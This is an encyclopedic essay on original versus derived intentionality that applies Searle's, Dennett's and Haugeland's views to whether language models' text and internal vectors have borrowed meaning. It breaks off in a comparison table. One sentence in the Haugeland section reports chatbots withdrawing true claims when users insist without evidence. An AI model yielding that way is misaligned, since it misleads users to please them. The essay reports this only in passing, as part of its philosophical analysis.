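# Original and derived intentionality, and whether AI content is borrowed from humans

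## What it means for a state or a sentence to be about something

In philosophy, intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief that the corner shop closes at six is about the shop. A street map of Paris is about Paris, and a road sign showing a leaping deer is about deer on the road ahead. Most things lack this property. In *Intentionality*, the philosophers Daniel Dennett and John Haugeland (1987) give the example of an iceberg, which people can have beliefs about but which is not itself about anything. The content of a belief, a sentence or a map is what it represents.

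Many philosophers have thought that beliefs and maps get their aboutness in different ways. A map is about Paris because people drew it and read it as a map of Paris. A belief can apparently be about Paris without anyone reading it or using it. Philosophers of mind have long disputed whether this contrast is real, and language models, the computer systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are a difficult new case. They also produce text about Paris, but they learned to do so from text that people wrote, so any content they have may seem to be borrowed from humans.

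Intentionality is the property of being about something. The word is misleading because it suggests intending, which is only one of the mental states that have intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Intentionality* also lists beliefs, hopes, judgments, love and hatred. Someone who is afraid of spiders need not intend anything, but the fear is still about spiders. The term comes from a Latin verb for aiming or pointing. Franz Brentano revived the idea in a book of 1874, where he claimed that all mental phenomena have intentionality and that nothing physical does.

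Being about something is also separate from being intelligent. The deer sign is about deer but has no intelligence. A program may beat every human at chess while philosophers still disagree about whether anything inside it is about chess in a way that doesn't depend on the people who built it.

Two marks set aboutness apart from ordinary physical relations. One is the possibility of being wrong. A map may show a bridge that the river carried off last winter, and then the map is in error; the river cannot be. A belief that a certain politician is a socialist is true if he is one and false if he isn't, and it has the same content either way. (Desires cannot be false, but they can go unfulfilled, which for present purposes comes to much the same thing.)

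The other mark is that the object need not exist. Cleopatra can kiss Caesar only if he exists, but a reader can love Anna Karenina, who never lived. Dennett and Haugeland's own examples are wanting a two-ton diamond, though there has never been one, and believing in Poseidon, as people once did. The idea of Poseidon does exist, but the believers' thoughts were not about that idea. A person who wants the diamond already has the idea of it, so the idea can't be what the person wants. Likewise, a belief that London is crowded is about the city, not anyone's idea of it.

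Two beliefs can also be about the same object but differ in content. Suppose that Ann is sitting next to Jones, who, unknown to her, is the Mad Strangler. It follows that she is sitting next to the Mad Strangler. But she can believe that Jones is harmless without believing that the Mad Strangler is harmless. A full description of her belief must therefore include how she thinks of the man as well as which man she is thinking of.

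Sentences and maps have these marks just as beliefs do, since a sentence can be false and a map can show a place that doesn't exist, such as Atlantis. The marks therefore help to distinguish things that have content from things that don't, but they don't show where the content comes from.

### The encyclopedia and its automated version

Dennett and Haugeland approach that question through a three-stage example that begins with a printed encyclopedia. The encyclopedia contains information about thousands of things, and how it does so is no great mystery. The printed sentence "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" is about Napoleon because it belongs to a language whose speakers have beliefs about him and want to tell one another about him. If there had never been any writers or readers, the marks would be only a pattern of ink.

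Next, someone puts all the data from the volumes into a computer and turns the index into the core of a question-answering program. Users now type questions and get answers instead of looking things up. A naive user might think another person was answering. On the traditional view, the program is a tool like the volumes it replaced, and its answers are about Napoleon only because of what people use it for. It has a goal of a sort, to answer questions correctly, but people gave it that goal for their own purposes.

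The next example is a chess program, which is less obviously a servant because its goal is to beat its human opponent, and perhaps to conceal a plan or set a trap. Some of its states represent the current position of the pieces, and its processes examine possible continuations of the game. A human author stood behind every sentence in the encyclopedia, but many of the positions the chess program examines are ones that no human has ever written down or will ever look at. Programmers decided that a certain arrangement of data would stand for the board, and each later position gets its meaning from that one decision. The traditional verdict is still that the program is a tool or a toy, and that the aboutness of its states comes from the people who made it and play against it.

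Derived intentionality is the aboutness that a thing has because of the intentional states of others who make, use or read it. Original intentionality is aboutness that nobody else's intentional states confer. Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, puts the case against thinking computers in these terms: the meaning of their symbols, like that of smoke signals and writing, is "essentially borrowed, hence derivative." (The philosopher John Searle adds a third category for mere manners of speaking, and "original" has itself carried more than one sense.)

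The distinction is appealing partly because anything that borrows its content must borrow it from something that already has content, and a chain of borrowing seems to need a starting point that did not borrow. The traditional view holds that human minds are that starting point, and so the source of all meaning. The encyclopedia story does not establish this. Dennett and Haugeland call the story persuasive but not really an argument, and Dennett rejects its moral because he holds that human minds have derived intentionality too. Still, most readers keep the same verdict as the story moves from printed paper to a machine that sets traps, which is a good indication of how strong the intuition is.

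### How a language model is made

From the outside, a language model looks much like the imaginary automated encyclopedia, but nobody types facts into the model or builds an index for it. It is a neural network, a large set of simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Engineers call these strengths weights, and GPT-3, a model from 2020, already had over a hundred billion of them.

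According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers start building a model by collecting an immense number of text examples from across the internet and filtering them to reduce duplicates and harmful material. Software then splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, and the network encodes each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The network uses the vectors of the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that might come next.

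Suppose the text reads "Napoleon was exiled to" and the next word is "Elba". An automatic procedure compares the network's prediction with the actual word and adjusts the weights slightly, so that "Elba" becomes more probable in that context and other words less so. It repeats this for weeks or months, over billions or trillions of examples. At the end, the network can continue almost any passage plausibly.

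As a by-product of the exercise, tokens that appear in similar contexts end up with vectors that lie close together, as Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. People tend to use words of similar meaning in similar contexts, so distances between vectors come to reflect similarities of meaning without any programmer specifying them.

Developers call this stage pre-training and the next one post-training. In post-training, they may train the model further on chosen examples, such as material from one specialist field. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts and training makes it more likely to produce ones like those that score well. The scores may reflect which answers people prefer. For mathematics and computer code, they can instead come from checking whether the answer is correct, in which case the standard is correctness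 rather than what any person wrote or liked.

Not all of the training material is written by people, either. Developers generate some of it with algorithms, and in distillation they train one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Calling the material "human text" is therefore a slight simplification. The philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald adopt it knowingly in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), where they treat the training text as the work of people while granting that large collections probably contain machine-written passages.

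After training, a user types a prompt, the network computes probabilities for the next token, and the system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Reasoning systems, which are more recent, generate intermediate steps before the final answer. Developers also connect models to tools such as web browsers and memory, creating agents that can carry out tasks as well as answer questions.

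### A model's text and its internal states

Suppose a user asks Claude for the capital of Spain, and it outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain." We can ask whether that sentence is about Madrid, and whether anything inside the model that helps produce the sentence is about Madrid. People often confuse these two questions, but answering one does not settle the other.

Stone and Stojnić (2026) discuss the example in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, where they make claims only about the sentence. They hold that it has its ordinary English meaning and is true, and that one can say so without crediting Claude with a mind, intentions or any understanding of the user. They argue partly from chatbot errors. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays, and it produced quotations from them that she had never written. We can call those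 quotations false only if we take the output to be about her essays. This is good evidence that people treat such text as having content. A sceptic can reply that readers supply the content themselves, as they would for letters the tide happened to scratch in the sand.

Lederman and Mahowald use a photocopier to draw the same distinction. Suppose a page from a biography of Shakespeare comes loose and flies into a faulty copier, which duplicates it by accident. The name on the copies still refers to Shakespeare, even though the copier doesn't refer to anybody. So words on a page can refer even when nobody refers to anything by producing them on that occasion.

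Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the vectors inside the model have a meaning that does not depend on human interpreters. Their question grew out of one that Stevan Harnad raised about symbols in 1990. Harnad imagined a system that knows no language and has to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each string of shapes it looks up leads only to more strings of shapes, never to the things the words stand for. A human who reads Chinese can interpret the entries, but on Harnad's view the shapes have no meaning without that human. A network that learns only from text seems to be in a similar position, with vectors in place of shapes.

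Even a favourable answer about the vectors would leave open whether the model has a mind. Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly say that they make no claim about understanding. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a related point against the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod, who argues that models produce words by exploiting a mapping between their internal states and states of affairs in the world. If he is right, the words have truth conditions, but it does not follow that the model uses the mapping intentionally or has any mental properties.

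"Borrowed" is a natural word for the content of both a model's text and its internal states. The text consists of words that people coined, arranged according to their grammar, and people read it as they read one another's writing. The internal states depend on weights that pre-training set by adjusting the network to match what people had written. If the vectors for "Napoleon" and "Elba" are related in an informative way, that is because human authors, who had beliefs about the man and the island, kept mentioning them together. If the training text had been random marks, the same procedure would have produced vectors that reflected only those marks.

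But "borrowed" can mean that the content came from other people or that it still depends on them. A schoolchild gets the name "Napoleon" from a teacher, but few would conclude that the child's later thoughts about Napoleon are about him only because the teacher, or anyone else, interprets them that way. Models plainly borrow from human text in the first sense. Further argument is needed to settle whether their content is derived in the sense defined above, and so exists only because others have the intentional states they have.

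That argument may turn out differently for a language model's text and its internal states, because people relate to them differently. The text is in a public language with settled conventions, and people read it, but hardly anyone reads the vectors that make up the internal states. No designer assigned the vectors their meanings either, as Terry Winograd did for SHRDLU, a program he wrote at MIT in 1968 that moved virtual blocks in response to typed commands. Winograd's hand-written rules fixed which features of the virtual world "red" and "block" stood for, and the chess program in the encyclopedia story is of the same kind. If a language model's vectors have derived content, it must have come through the training text, without anyone deciding what the vectors would mean.

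A parrot that has picked up an English phrase shows that a sentence and an internal state can get their content from different sources. If the phrase means anything, it does so because of English speakers, but what goes on in the parrot when it sees its seed tray does not depend on them. It is disputed whether a language model's text has even borrowed content. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning on an occasion only through a speaker's intentions, and that models have no intentions of the right kind. On their view, the sentence about Madrid expresses nothing true or false, although a user who reads it can still learn what the capital of Spain is.

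## Searle: intrinsic, derived and as-if intentionality

Searle drew distinctions that apply both to the chatbot's sentence about Madrid and to the machinery that produced it. From 1980 he called the aboutness of mental states "intrinsic", and he returned to the topic in *Intentionality and its place in nature* (1984). In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he explains the distinctions with three sentences about thirst. A person who has had nothing to drink all day says he is thirsty. A gardener whose lawn hasn't been watered for a week says it is thirsty. Someone tells a learner that the French sentence "j'ai grand soif" means "I am very thirsty".

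When a person says he is thirsty, his statement is true only if he has a certain feeling, and that feeling has intentionality because it involves a desire to drink. Searle calls this "intrinsic intentionality", which the person has regardless of what anyone else thinks of him. When a teacher says what a French sentence means, the sentence has intentionality too, since it literally has that meaning. Searle calls its intentionality "derived" because French speakers could have used the same string of letters to mean something else, or nothing. A lawn has no intentionality, and a gardener who calls it thirsty is only pointing out that it lacks water, a condition in which she would be thirsty herself. Searle calls such talk "as-if intentionality".

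Searle insists that as-if intentionality is not a kind of intentionality at all, so the three names are a little misleading. Derived intentionality, however, is real. Someone who translates the French sentence as "I am very hungry" has made a mistake, and a map that puts Sacramento in Nevada misrepresents California. But these facts depend on people, since the French sentence would have no meaning to mistranslate if nobody had ever spoken French.

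Searle says that he uses "intrinsic" only to mean real intentionality, as opposed to as-if or derived intentionality. The word can also mislead, because the moon has its mass intrinsically but is a satellite only in relation to the earth, and a reader might expect intrinsic intentionality to exclude any relation to things outside the head. Searle doesn't think intrinsic intentionality is mysterious, and his examples include wanting a cold beer. Endicott (1996), in *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity*, complains that Searle doesn't keep to his stated meaning, and sometimes calls a feature intrinsic if lower-level physical properties determine it, and sometimes if it can be defined in physical terms. This shift in meaning matters when Searle denies that computation is intrinsic to a machine.

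Searle argues that without a distinction between intrinsic and as-if intentionality, everything would have a mind. He quotes a pharmacology article that describes the wall of the intestine as a "gut brain" that senses the composition of food and makes decisions. He adds that a dropped stone behaves as if it wanted to reach the centre of the earth. In his view, anyone who takes the description of the gut literally has no principled reason to treat the stone differently.

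In *Intentionality and Perception*, a study of Searle's philosophy, Jafarov (2019) considers this criticism unfair to Dennett, who had already dealt with a similar case. Dennett imagined crediting a lectern with the belief that it is at the centre of the civilised world and the desire to stay there, but saw no need to, because physics already explains why it doesn't move. He can therefore exclude stones and lecterns without Searle's distinction, by asking whether attributing beliefs and desires to them helps us explain and predict what they do. Searle, however, wants a boundary that doesn't depend on anyone's explanations.

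### How sounds get their meaning

A sound wave is about something only because of what somebody does with it, so derived intentionality needs an explanation. Searle explains it using conditions of satisfaction, the conditions that must hold for a mental state to be satisfied. The belief that it is raining is satisfied if it is raining, and the desire to have the salt is satisfied if one gets the salt.

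Suppose a woman believes that it is raining and tells her husband so. She makes the sounds on purpose, as someone practising English pronunciation might, but she also means them to be true if it is raining and false if it isn't. Her belief already has those truth conditions, and she imposes them on the sounds by speaking. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Searle, John* (1998) likewise summarises the theory as holding that the conditions of satisfaction of speech acts derive from those of the corresponding psychological states. A request for the salt takes its conditions from a desire, and a promise to visit takes them from an intention.

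English speakers share conventions about which sentences express which beliefs, so a speaker doesn't have to give "It is raining" a meaning each time she says it. The sentence has a meaning even when nobody is saying it, but only because people maintain those conventions. The belief that it is raining doesn't depend on such conventions, since nobody had to decide that it would be true if it were raining. This is why Searle can say that language borrows its meaning from the mind without the mind having to borrow its content from anything else, and why he came to regard the philosophy of language as a branch of the philosophy of mind.

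### The Chinese room

Computers can process sentences apparently without having any beliefs or desires that could give the sentences their conditions. In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about simple stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt to a crisp and storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate it, the program could answer that he had not, although that isn't stated in the story. Some researchers held that a machine running such a program literally understands the story. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) tested this claim by imagining himself following the program's instructions.

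Searle imagines himself alone in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese, but he can recognise the characters by their shapes, and the rules specify which shapes to pass out in response to the ones that come in. The people outside call the incoming batches "a story" and "questions", and what he passes out "answers". He eventually follows the rules so well that nobody outside can distinguish his answers from a native speaker's. He still knows only which shapes follow which, and has no idea that the story is about a hamburger.

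Searle argues that the man in the Chinese room has everything the program could give a computer, yet doesn't understand Chinese, so running the program cannot be sufficient for understanding. Critics replied that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Others proposed putting the computer in a robot with a camera and moving limbs. Searle answers that the man would then receive more Chinese symbols, without knowing that some came from a camera.

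The characters in the room have meaning for the Chinese speakers who write the questions and read the answers, but not for the man, and no rule for shuffling the characters would change that. Searle concludes that whatever intentionality computers appear to have is "solely in the minds" of the people who program and use them.

Unlike Schank's program, a language model follows rules that nobody wrote, because training set its weights. This doesn't affect Searle's argument, which is meant to cover any formal rules, and a man with enough paper and patience could in principle do a neural network's arithmetic by hand. The step from the man to the system is more doubtful. Searle has the man memorise the rules and concludes that nothing in him understands Chinese. That follows only if the man would have to be aware of any understanding his activity produced, which defenders of the systems reply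 deny.

### Whether anything computes without an observer

In 1980 Searle took for granted that a computer at least manipulates symbols, but he later decided that he had conceded too much. *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990) argues that a physical process is a computation only relative to someone who treats it as one. A computer contains physical states such as voltages, not 0s and 1s. An engineer may let 4 volts stand for 0 and 7 volts for 1, but another could reverse the assignment, and nothing in the physics would favour either choice.

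Searle even says that the wall behind him is running WordStar, an early word-processing program, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same formal structure as the program. He grants that a stricter definition of computation, such as one requiring the right causal relations between program states, would probably exclude the wall, but he thinks the deeper problem would remain. We might find objects in nature that are shaped like chairs, but they wouldn't function as chairs until somebody used them or regarded them as chairs. In the same way, we might discover a pattern in the brain that matches a program, but it would still take an observer to make it a computation.

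This argument is separate from the Chinese room. In 1980 Searle held that symbols don't have meaning merely by being symbols, and ten years later he added that physical states aren't symbols merely by having certain physical properties. In Preston's reconstruction, the later argument implies that if computation depends on observers, it can never suffice for mental content, because a mental state has its content independently of observers. Searle makes an exception for a person who consciously works through a long division, because that person, unlike a pocket calculator, really is following rules.

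Searle doesn't deny that a machine contains physical patterns with causes and effects, only that calling them a computation names a further physical fact. This may matter little for language models. If an engineer alters certain voltages while a chatbot is working, its next word may change, and reinterpreting the voltages won't change it back. Endicott disputes Searle's arguments that a machine's symbols are less than fully real. But even if we grant Searle's point about computation, we can still ask whether the causal patterns themselves are about anything.

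### Sorting a thermostat and a chatbot

Searle returns to thermostats several times, partly because the computer scientist John McCarthy had written that they can be said to have beliefs. If someone says that a thermostat perceives a drop in temperature, the intentionality is as-if. Searle asks what it would take for the hunk of metal on the wall to have a real belief, which might be weak or strong, anxious or dogmatic. The reading on the thermostat's display, however, has derived intentionality. "19°" represents the temperature because people calibrated the instrument and know how to read it, and the reading can be wrong. In an exchange in The New York Review of Books, Searle groups temperature gauges with books and computers as things that contain information only relative to observers.

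The chatbot's "Madrid is the capital of Spain" looks like a clear case of derived intentionality. It is an English sentence, and it has a meaning in English just as "j'ai grand soif" has one in French. But on Searle's account of speech, somebody must impose conditions of satisfaction on the words when they are used, and if he is right about programs, the chatbot has no intention with which to do it. Perhaps the conventions of English are enough, or perhaps the user supplies the meaning by reading the sentence. His remark about the minds of programmers and users leaves room for several answers. (Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that the sentence has even derived meaning.)

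A vector inside the model is harder to classify. Its numbers have derived content, because engineers decided which voltages would count as which numbers, but no one decided that a particular list of numbers would stand for Napoleon. The closest case Searle discusses is a theory by the vision scientist David Marr, who held that the brain constructs a sketch of the visible scene at a stage nobody can become conscious of. Searle rejects this because he holds that a state can be about something only if its owner could in principle become conscious of that content. As Dennett (1993) explains in *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle treats the intentionality of such supposed representations as merely as-if. If Searle is right about Marr's sketch, the vector's intentionality should also be merely as-if.

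Suppose a researcher finds a pattern in the model's vectors that appears whenever the text is about Napoleon, and starts using it as a gauge. By the reasoning about chairs, the pattern then acquires derived content, although the model has not changed and answers questions about Napoleon as it did before. Searle could accept this without contradiction, since he never claimed that derived content explains how a machine works. But the pattern already had some property that made it a good gauge, and neither "as-if" nor "derived" describes that property.

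A statement that the model "wants" to help seems easier to classify. Searle says that his carburettor knows when to enrich the mixture, and he regards such talk as harmless as long as nobody takes it literally. By that standard, the model's wish to help is as-if. If the chatbot outputs "I want to help", the English sentence still has its usual meaning, but on Searle's view the machine has no desire that would make it true. He took the same view of hostile machines. The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) reports his assurance that we need not worry about superintelligent computers "intentionally setting out on their own to destroy us." This is little reassurance, because a machine that behaves as if it wanted to do harm can do just as much harm as one that really wants to.

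But the developers did train the model to be helpful, so one could say that its goal is derived from theirs, as a map's content is derived from the map-maker's. Similarly, according to teaching notes on Searle from SIUE (Southern Illinois University Edwardsville), a chess computer has at most a derivative intentionality that depends on its programmers. Jafarov deliberately doesn't distinguish "derived" from "as-if" intentionality when he discusses Dennett's criticism, because he thinks the difference makes no sense in that context.

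According to Searle, derived and as-if intentionality are easy to confuse because our tools are extensions of our purposes, so we find it natural to speak of them as if they had purposes of their own. We want an automatic door to open at the right moment, so we say that it knows when to open. But wanting a thing to do a job is different from making it represent something. The maker of a thermostat intends it to keep the house warm, and intends the figures on its display to stand for degrees. People imposed conditions of satisfaction only on the figures, so only the figures have derived intentionality.

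This seems the best way to draw the boundary on Searle's behalf. It gives the right results for doors and maps but works less well for a trained model. When people score a chatbot's answers for helpfulness, they impose a standard that the answers can fail to meet. But they don't decide that any state inside the machine should stand for a wish to help, and most of them have never seen its internal states.

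### The objection that there is no test

All derived intentionality depends on intrinsic intentionality, so it would be useful to know which things have the intrinsic kind. Critics complained from the start that Searle offers no way to find out. He allowed in 1980 that materials quite unlike our own might support a mind, and a commentator on *Minds, brains, and programs* asked how he would know that he had built one out of silicon.

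Dennett presses the objection with one of Searle's thought experiments, in which surgeons gradually replace a failing brain with silicon chips. In one version, the patient's mental life carries on as before. In another, his conscious experience shrinks towards nothing while his body behaves normally, and he hears his own voice report a red object that he can't see. Searle takes the chips in this version to reproduce the patient's behaviour without his mind. Dennett replies that Searle has overlooked the possibility that the patient is dying while a new conscious subject, with his memories and his name, has begun to speak through his mouth. Searle, Dennett writes, has left us "no resources at all with which to investigate" this possibility. Neither the patient's own experience nor any examination of neurons and chips could settle the matter, and the surgeons could not even distinguish this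 patient from one who was perfectly well.

He makes the same complaint about spiders. Suppose one state of a spider's nervous system varies with the position of a fly in the web, and another with the best route to the fly. For Searle, a biologist who says these states represent the fly and the route is literally right only if the spider is conscious. He allows that consciousness comes in degrees, but he thinks a creature either has some or has none, and he admits he has no idea whether fleas, crabs or snails have any. He also holds that even the heart has a function only relative to people who value what it does, so he would not accept biological function or natural selection as a source of content.

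Searle's answer begins with the first person. He knows he is thirsty because he feels thirsty, and he needs no test to establish that such a state exists. When he says that somebody else is thirsty, he is attributing that same state to them, though their behaviour may be his evidence for it. He thinks the demand for a behavioural test confuses the evidence with the state. He also thinks we can be unsure whether fleas have intrinsic intentionality without abolishing the distinction between intrinsic and as-if intentionality, just as twilight doesn't abolish the difference between day and night.

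He also denies that behaviour is ever our only evidence that something has a mind. We attribute minds to dogs partly because we can't otherwise make sense of what they do, and partly because we can see that they are made of similar stuff to us, with eyes, noses and skin. Searle says we would at first attribute a mind to a robot that behaved just like a person, but would stop doing so if we learned that a formal program accounted for all its behaviour.

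Searle's standard for these judgments is causal. Brains produce intentional states, so anything else that produces them must have the relevant causal powers. He does not insist on neurons, and in a 1990 letter to The New York Review of Books he rejected the view that a computer could not be conscious because it was made of transistors. But he also wrote that the processes by which brains cause consciousness were still largely unknown. Until someone identifies those processes, the standard won't help the biologist judge her spider or an engineer judge a new machine.

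Searle can argue that minds may exist without a test for them, just as stars had a chemical composition before anyone could measure it. His claim that running a program is never sufficient by itself for thinking doesn't need a test either, because it rests on the Chinese room argument. But he agrees that human brains, which do think, also run any number of programs under some description. So to show that a particular computer doesn't think, he also needs the premise that its hardware lacks the causal powers that brains have, and he can't offer direct evidence for that while those powers remain unidentified.

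Dennett also points to a passage where Searle seems to allow behaviour as evidence of consciousness after all. Searle suggests that consciousness evolved because it makes animals more flexible and creative than unconscious mechanisms would be. If so, Dennett argues, a patient whose body remains as flexible and creative as ever should conclude that the silicon is probably conscious. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's versatility would be some evidence of a mind. It would be weaker evidence, though, because the chatbot learned from a huge amount of text written by conscious people, which may explain much of its versatility.

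## Haugeland: original meaning without intrinsic meaning

Searle held that minds have meaning intrinsically and that marks get their meaning from minds. Haugeland agreed that no mark means anything in itself, but he thought symbols inside a working machine might differ from symbols on a page, because the machine does something with them. If the machine keeps producing sensible outputs from its inputs, perhaps its symbols have a meaning that no user supplied.

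Haugeland developed the idea in *Semantic engines* and then at book length in *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985). He starts from a puzzle about reasoning that computers seemed to solve. Whether a step in reasoning is correct depends on what the thoughts mean, so it seems that something in the head must understand the thoughts to apply the rules to them. That something would be a little person whose own thinking we would then have to explain. But if nothing in the head takes account of the meanings, it is hard to see why the result should count as reasoning.

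### Semantic engines

A formal system is like a game with definite pieces (tokens), a starting position, and rules about which moves are allowed. Haugeland's example is peg solitaire, in which one peg jumps over another into an empty hole and the player removes the peg in between. Nothing outside the board matters, each peg is definitely in a hole or not, and a player can check any move in a finite number of steps. One could play the same game with marbles or, on a big enough board, with helicopters. According to Haugeland, a computer is an automatic formal system, meaning a physical device that makes the moves by itself, like a chess set that plays without players.

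So far the tokens mean nothing. An interpretation is a systematic account of what they all stand for. A semantic engine (Haugeland takes the term from Dennett) is an automatic formal system with an interpretation under which its outputs consistently make sense.

Suppose someone finds a machine that prints strings such as "=5=1÷". As ordinary arithmetic this is gibberish, but the finder can treat it as a code. The machine uses fifteen different tokens, so there are over a trillion ways to shuffle their usual meanings. Here are three of its outputs under two of Haugeland's codes:

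| Output | One code | Another code |
|---|---|---|
| =5=1÷ | 9 ÷ 9 = 8 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 71÷92× | 1 = 83 + 7 | 9 = 27 ÷ 3 |
| 84−1×5= | 2 × 6 = 7 ÷ 9 | 8 − 4 = 3 + 1 |

In the code on the right, "=" stands for one, "5" for plus, "1" for equals and "÷" for two. Haugeland prefers this code partly because it connects the machine to facts about numbers. If the machine has printed "7401", which reads "9 − 6 =", the finder can predict that the next token will be "×", which stands for three. The other code doesn't help the finder make this prediction. Haugeland also thinks that a reading that makes almost everything false is hardly a reading, because constant falsehood is a kind of nonsense.

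The machine only follows rules about tokens and never uses the code. But if its starting tokens are true under the interpretation, and its rules lead only from truths to truths, everything it prints will be true. As Haugeland puts it, "the semantics will take care of itself." Nothing inside the machine has to understand arithmetic, so the little person is unnecessary.

Outside mathematics, an output needs more than truth to make sense. If we ask a machine for the capital of Illinois, "Springfield" is a sensible answer, and even "Chicago", though false, makes more sense than an irrelevant truth about numbers. If the machine has sensors, we shouldn't interpret the token that regularly appears when a rabbit runs past as "flaming giraffe". Haugeland admits that he knows of no satisfactory philosophical account of making sense, which leaves his definition rather vague on its most important point.

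A language model fits the definition quite well. Its tokens are definite, the position is the text so far, and each move adds a token. Most of its outputs make sense when interpreted as English. But nobody gave it rules that lead only from truths to truths, and it sometimes invents quotations.

### Whose sense is it?

The finder of the arithmetic machine discovers the code rather than imposing it, but I don't think this shows that the meaning belongs to the machine. Suppose an archaeologist digs up an encyclopedia in cipher, and only one key turns it into sensible English. She discovers the key too, but the encyclopedia's content still comes from the people who wrote it. The arithmetic machine presumably had a designer, who chose its rules because they lead from truths to truths, so the designer could be the source of the sense we find in its output.

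More than one code makes every output true. Suppose we keep the first code but read every number as negative. "1 + 1 = 2" then means that minus one plus minus one is minus two, which is also true. If we also read multiplication and division as including the instruction "then reverse the sign", multiplying minus twelve by minus four gives minus forty-eight, and every output is still true. The new reading is clumsier, but the machine would run the same way under either reading.

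Haugeland has a better argument, about how a whole system behaves. He calls the charge that a computer's meaning is only borrowed a "hollow shell" objection. The objection is that a machine could act exactly as if it understood and still lack an essential ingredient, here original intentionality. Similarly, one might say that no drink made from coal tar could be wine, whatever it tasted like. Searle's Chinese room argument is an objection of this kind.

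In reply, Haugeland asks what the missing ingredient would be. Unless it is magic, it must depend on the object's structure or on how the object is disposed to behave in its environment. Unlike a book, which pays no attention to what is printed in it, a perfect robot would act on its opinions, defend them and change them when faced with contrary evidence. Haugeland writes that this would suggest "they really are the robot's own opinions."

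The robot's revisions of its opinions can be its own even though its designer gave it the disposition to make them. A teacher may give a child the habit of checking her sums, and the checking is still the child's. If the robot replaces its rabbit token because the animal turns out to be a hare, nobody's interpretation of the token explains the change. This is a good reason to treat the robot differently from a book. It doesn't apply to the arithmetic machine, which never checks its outputs against anything.

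A chatbot is somewhere in between. It may defend its claim about Madrid and withdraw a false claim when the user supplies evidence, but it sometimes withdraws true claims when the user insists without evidence that they are false.

Lacking meaning of one's own may also be different from failing to do a task. *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* treats missing intentionality as one of the most serious reasons for denying that a pocket calculator really calculates, but not a compelling one.

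Haugeland himself thought that a different objection was more likely to succeed. On this "poor substitute" objection, computers will never even act as if they had the full range of human common sense, just as there may be no way to make coal tar taste like wine. One of his examples of a hard task was carrying on a normal conversation. Chatbots now do this routinely, so a critic of machine meaning today has more need of the hollow shell objection. (Haugeland later asked more of a thinker than sensible behaviour, and told Pagondiotis, in *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, that responsibility is the defining feature of human intelligence.)

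### Three places to look for original intentionality

If some things borrow their content, we can ask where that content originally comes from. In *The Intentionality All-Stars* (1990), Haugeland sorted philosophers' answers into three families and assigned each a base on an imaginary baseball team.

Neo-Cartesians locate original intentionality in symbols inside the head. Jerry Fodor, for example, held that we think in an inner language, and that spoken sentences get their content from inner ones. Neo-behaviourists, such as Dennett, look instead at how the whole organism interacts with its world. On their view, a dog believes that there is a bone under the hedge if attributing that belief to it makes the best sense of its behaviour, even if no single brain state stands for the bone. Neo-pragmatists start from a community's norms, which make some uses of a word correct and others mistaken.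 They hold that individuals have contentful thoughts by taking part in practices governed by such norms.

A semantic engine combines ideas from two of the three families. Its tokens are inner symbols, as in neo-Cartesianism, but they mean something only if the system makes sense in its dealings with the world, which is closer to neo-behaviourism. To apply the three families to a language model, we would examine its vectors, its behaviour, and its place, if any, in a community of speakers.

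None of the three families has prevailed over the others. Hutto and Satne (2015), in *The natural origins of content*, argue that the three should work as a team, and that philosophers should stop assuming that all intentionality involves content. Sterelny, in *Content, Control and Display*, agrees that all three have something to contribute but combines them differently. The boundaries between the families are also loose. *The primacy of skilled intentionality* reports that Hutto and Satne find neo-Cartesian theories most compelling when they appeal to natural selection and learning, which concern an organism's history as well as the symbols in its head.

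Rosenberg (2015), in *The Genealogy of Content or the Future of an Illusion*, concludes that there is no content at all. He agrees with neo-Cartesians that any content would have to be mental originally, and with neo-behaviourists that attributing content is basically a way to predict behaviour. He also accepts the neo-pragmatist idea that language comes first, but he thinks language gives us only an illusion of content, which we then carry over to thought. A neo-behaviourist needn't accept this conclusion, since attributing content may help predict behaviour because it describes something real.

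### Four meanings of "original"

Some of these disagreements are partly verbal, because philosophers have used "original" for at least four different properties.

The basic requirement for original meaning is that nobody else's intentional states confer the content. A speed-limit sign fails this test because the authorities gave its number its meaning. But the sign's content is still determinate, since there is a fact about whether the limit is 50 or 60. So content can be determinate even when other people have conferred it.

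Content may also be original in the stronger sense of being independent of observers, so that the state has it whatever anyone thinks or would think. Suppose lightning fused Haugeland's arithmetic machine out of ore in a cave that nobody ever entered. One could still hold that its tokens are about numbers, but only in the sense that an interpreter who found them could make sense of them that way. Their content would then depend on possible observers, even though no actual person had given it to them.

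A third property is independence from relations to the world, history or a community. Suppose Tom once met Ada and remembers her, but has never heard of her identical twin. If he had met the twin instead, his brain might now be in exactly the same state, but he would be remembering the twin. Which sister he remembers depends on a past event outside his head, not on an observer's decision, so his memory can be independent of observers without being independent of history.

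The last property is determinacy. A dog that hears a car and runs to the door may expect its owner, or somebody who will feed it, and its behaviour may fit both descriptions equally well. There may be no further fact about which it expects, in which case its expectation has indeterminate content, even though nobody else gave it that content.

On human thought, five of the main parties take these positions:

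| | Not conferred by others | Independent of observers | Independent of world, history and community | Determinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searle | Affirms | Affirms | Affirms | Affirms |
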